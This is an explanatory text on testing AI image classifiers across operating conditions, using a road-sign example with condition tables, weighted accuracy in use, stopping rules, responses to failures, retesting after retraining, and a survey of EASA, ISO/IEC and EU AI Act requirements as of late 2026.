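The people who decide whether to use a classifier seldom look at the test images, so they depend on the tester's report. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask the developer of an AI system, including what the limits of its intended use are and whether the test evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. The tester can't answer either question with a list of accuracies unless the report also states what the tests left out.

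### A filled-in report

In the road-sign example, a tester ran the classifier on 200 generated images and 40 photographs for each of five conditions. The classifier must reach 90% accuracy in every condition.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Factors and levels | Time: day, night. Weather: clear, rain, fog |
| Combinations tried | 5 of 6 |
| Combination omitted | Foggy night, because the generator drew unreadable signs and nobody had photographs |
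| Failure condition | Rain at night |
| Evidence from real data | 26 of 40 photographs correct; the tester chose them before running the classifier |
| Factors not tested | Snow, dirt on the lens, damaged signs, size and distance of the sign |
| Versions | Classifier, generator, prompts and date of the test |

| Condition | Generated images | Photographs | 95% interval, photographs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
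| Clear day | 90% | 97.5% | 87–100% | Open |
| Rain by day | 84% | 95% | 83–99% | Open |
| Dry night | 80% | 90% | 77–96% | Open |
| Fog by day | 62% | 92.5% | 80–97% | Open |
| Rainy night | 45% | 65% | 50–78% | Below 90% |

Only the rainy night has an interval entirely below 90%. No condition has an interval entirely above 90%, so the tester can't yet report that the classifier meets the requirement anywhere, even on clear days. Marking the other four conditions "passed" would hide the fact that they have too few photographs to decide. On clear days, 97 correct answers out of 100 would put the entire interval above 90%.

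The description of a failure condition should name as few levels as the evidence allows. If the classifier fails on rainy nights with both sharp and blurred pictures, the tester can leave focus out. If all the pictures were sharp, the tester has to report that. The orange minivan needs its full description, because Metzen and colleagues did not test whether the classifier also fails under a shorter one.

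A program can list the missing combinations of known levels. Experts have to write the entry for untested factors, and it will never be complete.

### From test conditions to accuracy in use

Accuracy in use is weighted in the same way as the overall risk. If the conditions cover the whole domain without overlapping, it is the sum of each condition's frequency, $p(z)$, times its conditional accuracy, $a(z)$:

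$$A = \sum_z p(z)\,a(z)$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images in clear weather and 60% in fog. Where fog makes up 1% of use, its accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 98\% + 0.01 \times 60\% = 97.6\%$$

and where fog makes up 20%, it is

$$0.80 \times 98\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 90.4\%.$$

The plain average over the two test conditions is 79%, which would be the accuracy only in a place with fog half the time.

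The road-sign classifier's unweighted average accuracy over the five sets of photographs is 88%. Suppose clear days make up 59% of use, dry nights 22%, rainy days 12%, rainy nights 4%, foggy days 2% and foggy nights 1%. The five tested conditions then contribute 93.2 percentage points to overall accuracy. Foggy nights were not tested, so accuracy there could be anything from 0% to 100%, and overall accuracy lies between 93.2% and 94.2%, ignoring sampling error. An untested condition that made up 10% of use would widen this range to ten points.

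The frequencies have to come from records of actual use, such as weather data for the relevant roads. Metzen and colleagues warn that they can change when a classifier moves to a new domain. The tester should therefore publish the conditional accuracies alongside the weighted figure, so that a user elsewhere can recalculate it with other frequencies. The recalculated figure holds only if fog in the new place is about as thick as it was in the test.

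### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers can estimate how reliable a classifier is in ordinary use from inputs drawn from an operational profile, but not from inputs picked to expose faults. Sampling from the profile uses most of the test budget on common cases, so testing can miss rare faults.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (ODD stands for operational design domain), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) want tests of every relevant combination of conditions, however unlikely, though they acknowledge that this can direct effort towards situations that hardly ever occur. They also cite a classical model in which a test reveals a fault only if the program executes the faulty code, the execution produces a wrong internal state, and that state reaches the output. Covering a condition guarantees only the first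 of these. For example, a classifier with 60% accuracy in fog will probably pass a test with a single foggy image.

In the road-sign example, the two aims call for dividing the photographs differently among conditions. With 40 photographs per condition, the estimate of overall accuracy in use has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Clear days account for 61% of the variance behind that margin, and rainy nights for less than 3%. Testers would learn more about the failure from extra photographs of rainy nights, but those photographs would barely reduce the margin of error.

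One set of tests can serve both aims if the tester samples rare conditions heavily and then applies the weights in the formula. However, the images within each condition must be a fair sample of that condition. This excludes images that a search selected because the classifier got them wrong, and it allows generated images only as far as checks on real data support their use.

### Four stopping rules

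| Stop when | What the tester may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every t-way combination has enough images | No combination of up to $t$ listed levels causes a large drop on its own | Failures that need more levels, and unlisted factors |
| The interval is narrow enough | Accuracy in this condition probably lies within the interval | All other conditions |
| The search yields no new failures | This search has stopped being productive | Whether a different search would find more |
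| The budget is spent | Only what the completed tests show | Everything untested |

A target for neuron coverage can't replace any of these, since it ignores whether the answers are correct.

Stefani and colleagues demonstrate the strictest version of the first rule, in which every combination of all factors needs a test. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these into intervals gives

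$$100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000$$

combinations. The researchers kept the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. They then removed encounters that could not become dangerous in time. At a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an altitude difference of more than

$$100 + 53.3\,\tau \text{ feet}$$

cannot shrink to the danger limit of 100 feet within $\tau$ seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, and 76,416 combinations remained. Their existing simulation data, 1.97 million records, had reached 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. A large dataset is therefore no evidence of broad coverage.

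Even 100% coverage would include no encounter with a climbing or descending intruder. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because the system under test can advise a pilot to reverse direction, and wrong advice could make a harmless encounter dangerous. Testers should list each exclusion with its reason. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered after one test and call such coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

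The interval rule produces more false alarms if the tester checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as accuracy seems significantly below the requirement. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the overall risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of images in advance. About 140 images are enough for a margin of five points around an accuracy of 90%. Alternatively, the tester can use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues.

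What a tester can conclude from finding no failures depends on how the conditions were chosen. If 299 randomly chosen conditions produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the classifier fails under fewer than 1% of conditions, provided that each test would have detected a failure. This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because the conditions aren't chosen at random. In the dog study, the researchers knew when Bayesian optimisation had found all the worst conditions only because they had already measured the whole domain.

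In practice, testing often stops when the budget runs out. A tester can still spend the budget well by choosing tests that could change the decision about when to use the classifier. The classifier is clearly unfit for rainy nights, so 100 more photographs of them would probably not change that decision, whereas 100 more of dry nights could determine whether anyone may use it after dark.

### Responding to a failure condition

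The quickest response is to **restrict the operating conditions**. EASA's guidance on machine learning allows a developer to set narrower limits for the machine-learning component than for the surrounding system, such as stricter weather limits. Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of permitting operation only between 10 am and 2 pm, and add that something must monitor the conditions during operation. For the road-sign classifier, a clock and a rain sensor could do this. Excluding all rainy and foggy nights would rule out 5% of use and raise the estimated accuracy on the rest to 95.3%. But the restriction fails if the sensor misses light rain, and it is impossible if nobody can recognise the condition from outside, as with the cluster of X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues found.

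A classifier can also **abstain** on individual inputs and leave them to a person or a backup system. Suppose it abstains on 16 of the 40 rainy-night photographs, including 12 of the 14 it would get wrong. It is then right on 22 of the remaining 24, or 92%. The report must give both this accuracy and the share of images left unanswered, which is 40%. If abstention depends on the classifier's confidence, it won't catch errors made with high confidence. A car also needs a safe fallback for when the classifier abstains.

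**Collecting data and retraining** addresses the failure itself. Metzen and colleagues note that examples of a failing subgroup can be used for training. Narrowly targeted images may not be best, though, since random balanced images helped more in Sarkar's experiments. Retraining takes longer than imposing a restriction, so a developer may need to keep a restriction in place until the retrained version passes its tests.

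**Choosing another model** makes sense when an available one does well under the conditions that matter. The developer should run the whole test suite on it, because a replacement that classifies signs correctly on rainy nights may misclassify them in fog.

### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can change a network's answers to any input, so the tester has to repeat all the tests, including those the old version passed. Suppose new training images raise accuracy on rainy nights from 65% to 90% but lower it on dry nights from 90% to 85%. With the frequencies above, the gain adds 1.0 percentage point to the accuracy in use and the loss subtracts 1.1. The retrained classifier is therefore slightly less accurate overall, which a test of rainy nights alone would not show.

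The images should be new. If the old ones were used in training, the network may have memorised their labels. Even if they weren't, reusing them makes the test scores misleading. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 85% on rainy nights, and keeps the one that scores best on the same 40 images. That version will score about 93% on average, by luck alone. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one.

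New photographs of the same street can show the same signs, so new inputs should include other places and objects. The tester can still use the old images to check whether particular errors have gone, but should report those results separately.

Besides retraining, EASA's guidance covers moving an approved function to another airport, giving it a new task or running it on different hardware. In each case, the developer must again confirm that the test data suit the operating conditions and that the verification is complete.

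### Official requirements in late 2026

EASA's main guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. In it, EASA asks developers to define the operating parameters and their ranges, and to show that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). For safety-related uses, the test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do. Developers should also test in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

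That phrase resembles pairwise testing, although it does not specify how many tests each pair of levels needs. Stefani and colleagues interpret the demand for complete coverage much more strictly, as requiring a test of every relevant combination. Under the guidance, the developer decides what performance levels are acceptable, since these depend on how the classifier is used.

The concept paper is guidance, and its successor is still a draft. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to techniques such as reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence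 consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. In September 2026 EASA still described the specifications as a proposal.

In November 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, a voluntary technical specification for testing AI systems. Testers who follow it choose test techniques based on a system's risks. It also covers how to apply the existing international templates for software test documentation to AI. Related parts of the series deal with verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and generative text systems.

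Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but sets no percentage. Providers must declare the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that postpones them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026).

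A provider might declare a single overall accuracy under Article 15, but Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. If a high-risk system read road signs as badly on rainy nights as this one does, the provider would have to mention rainy nights in the instructions.
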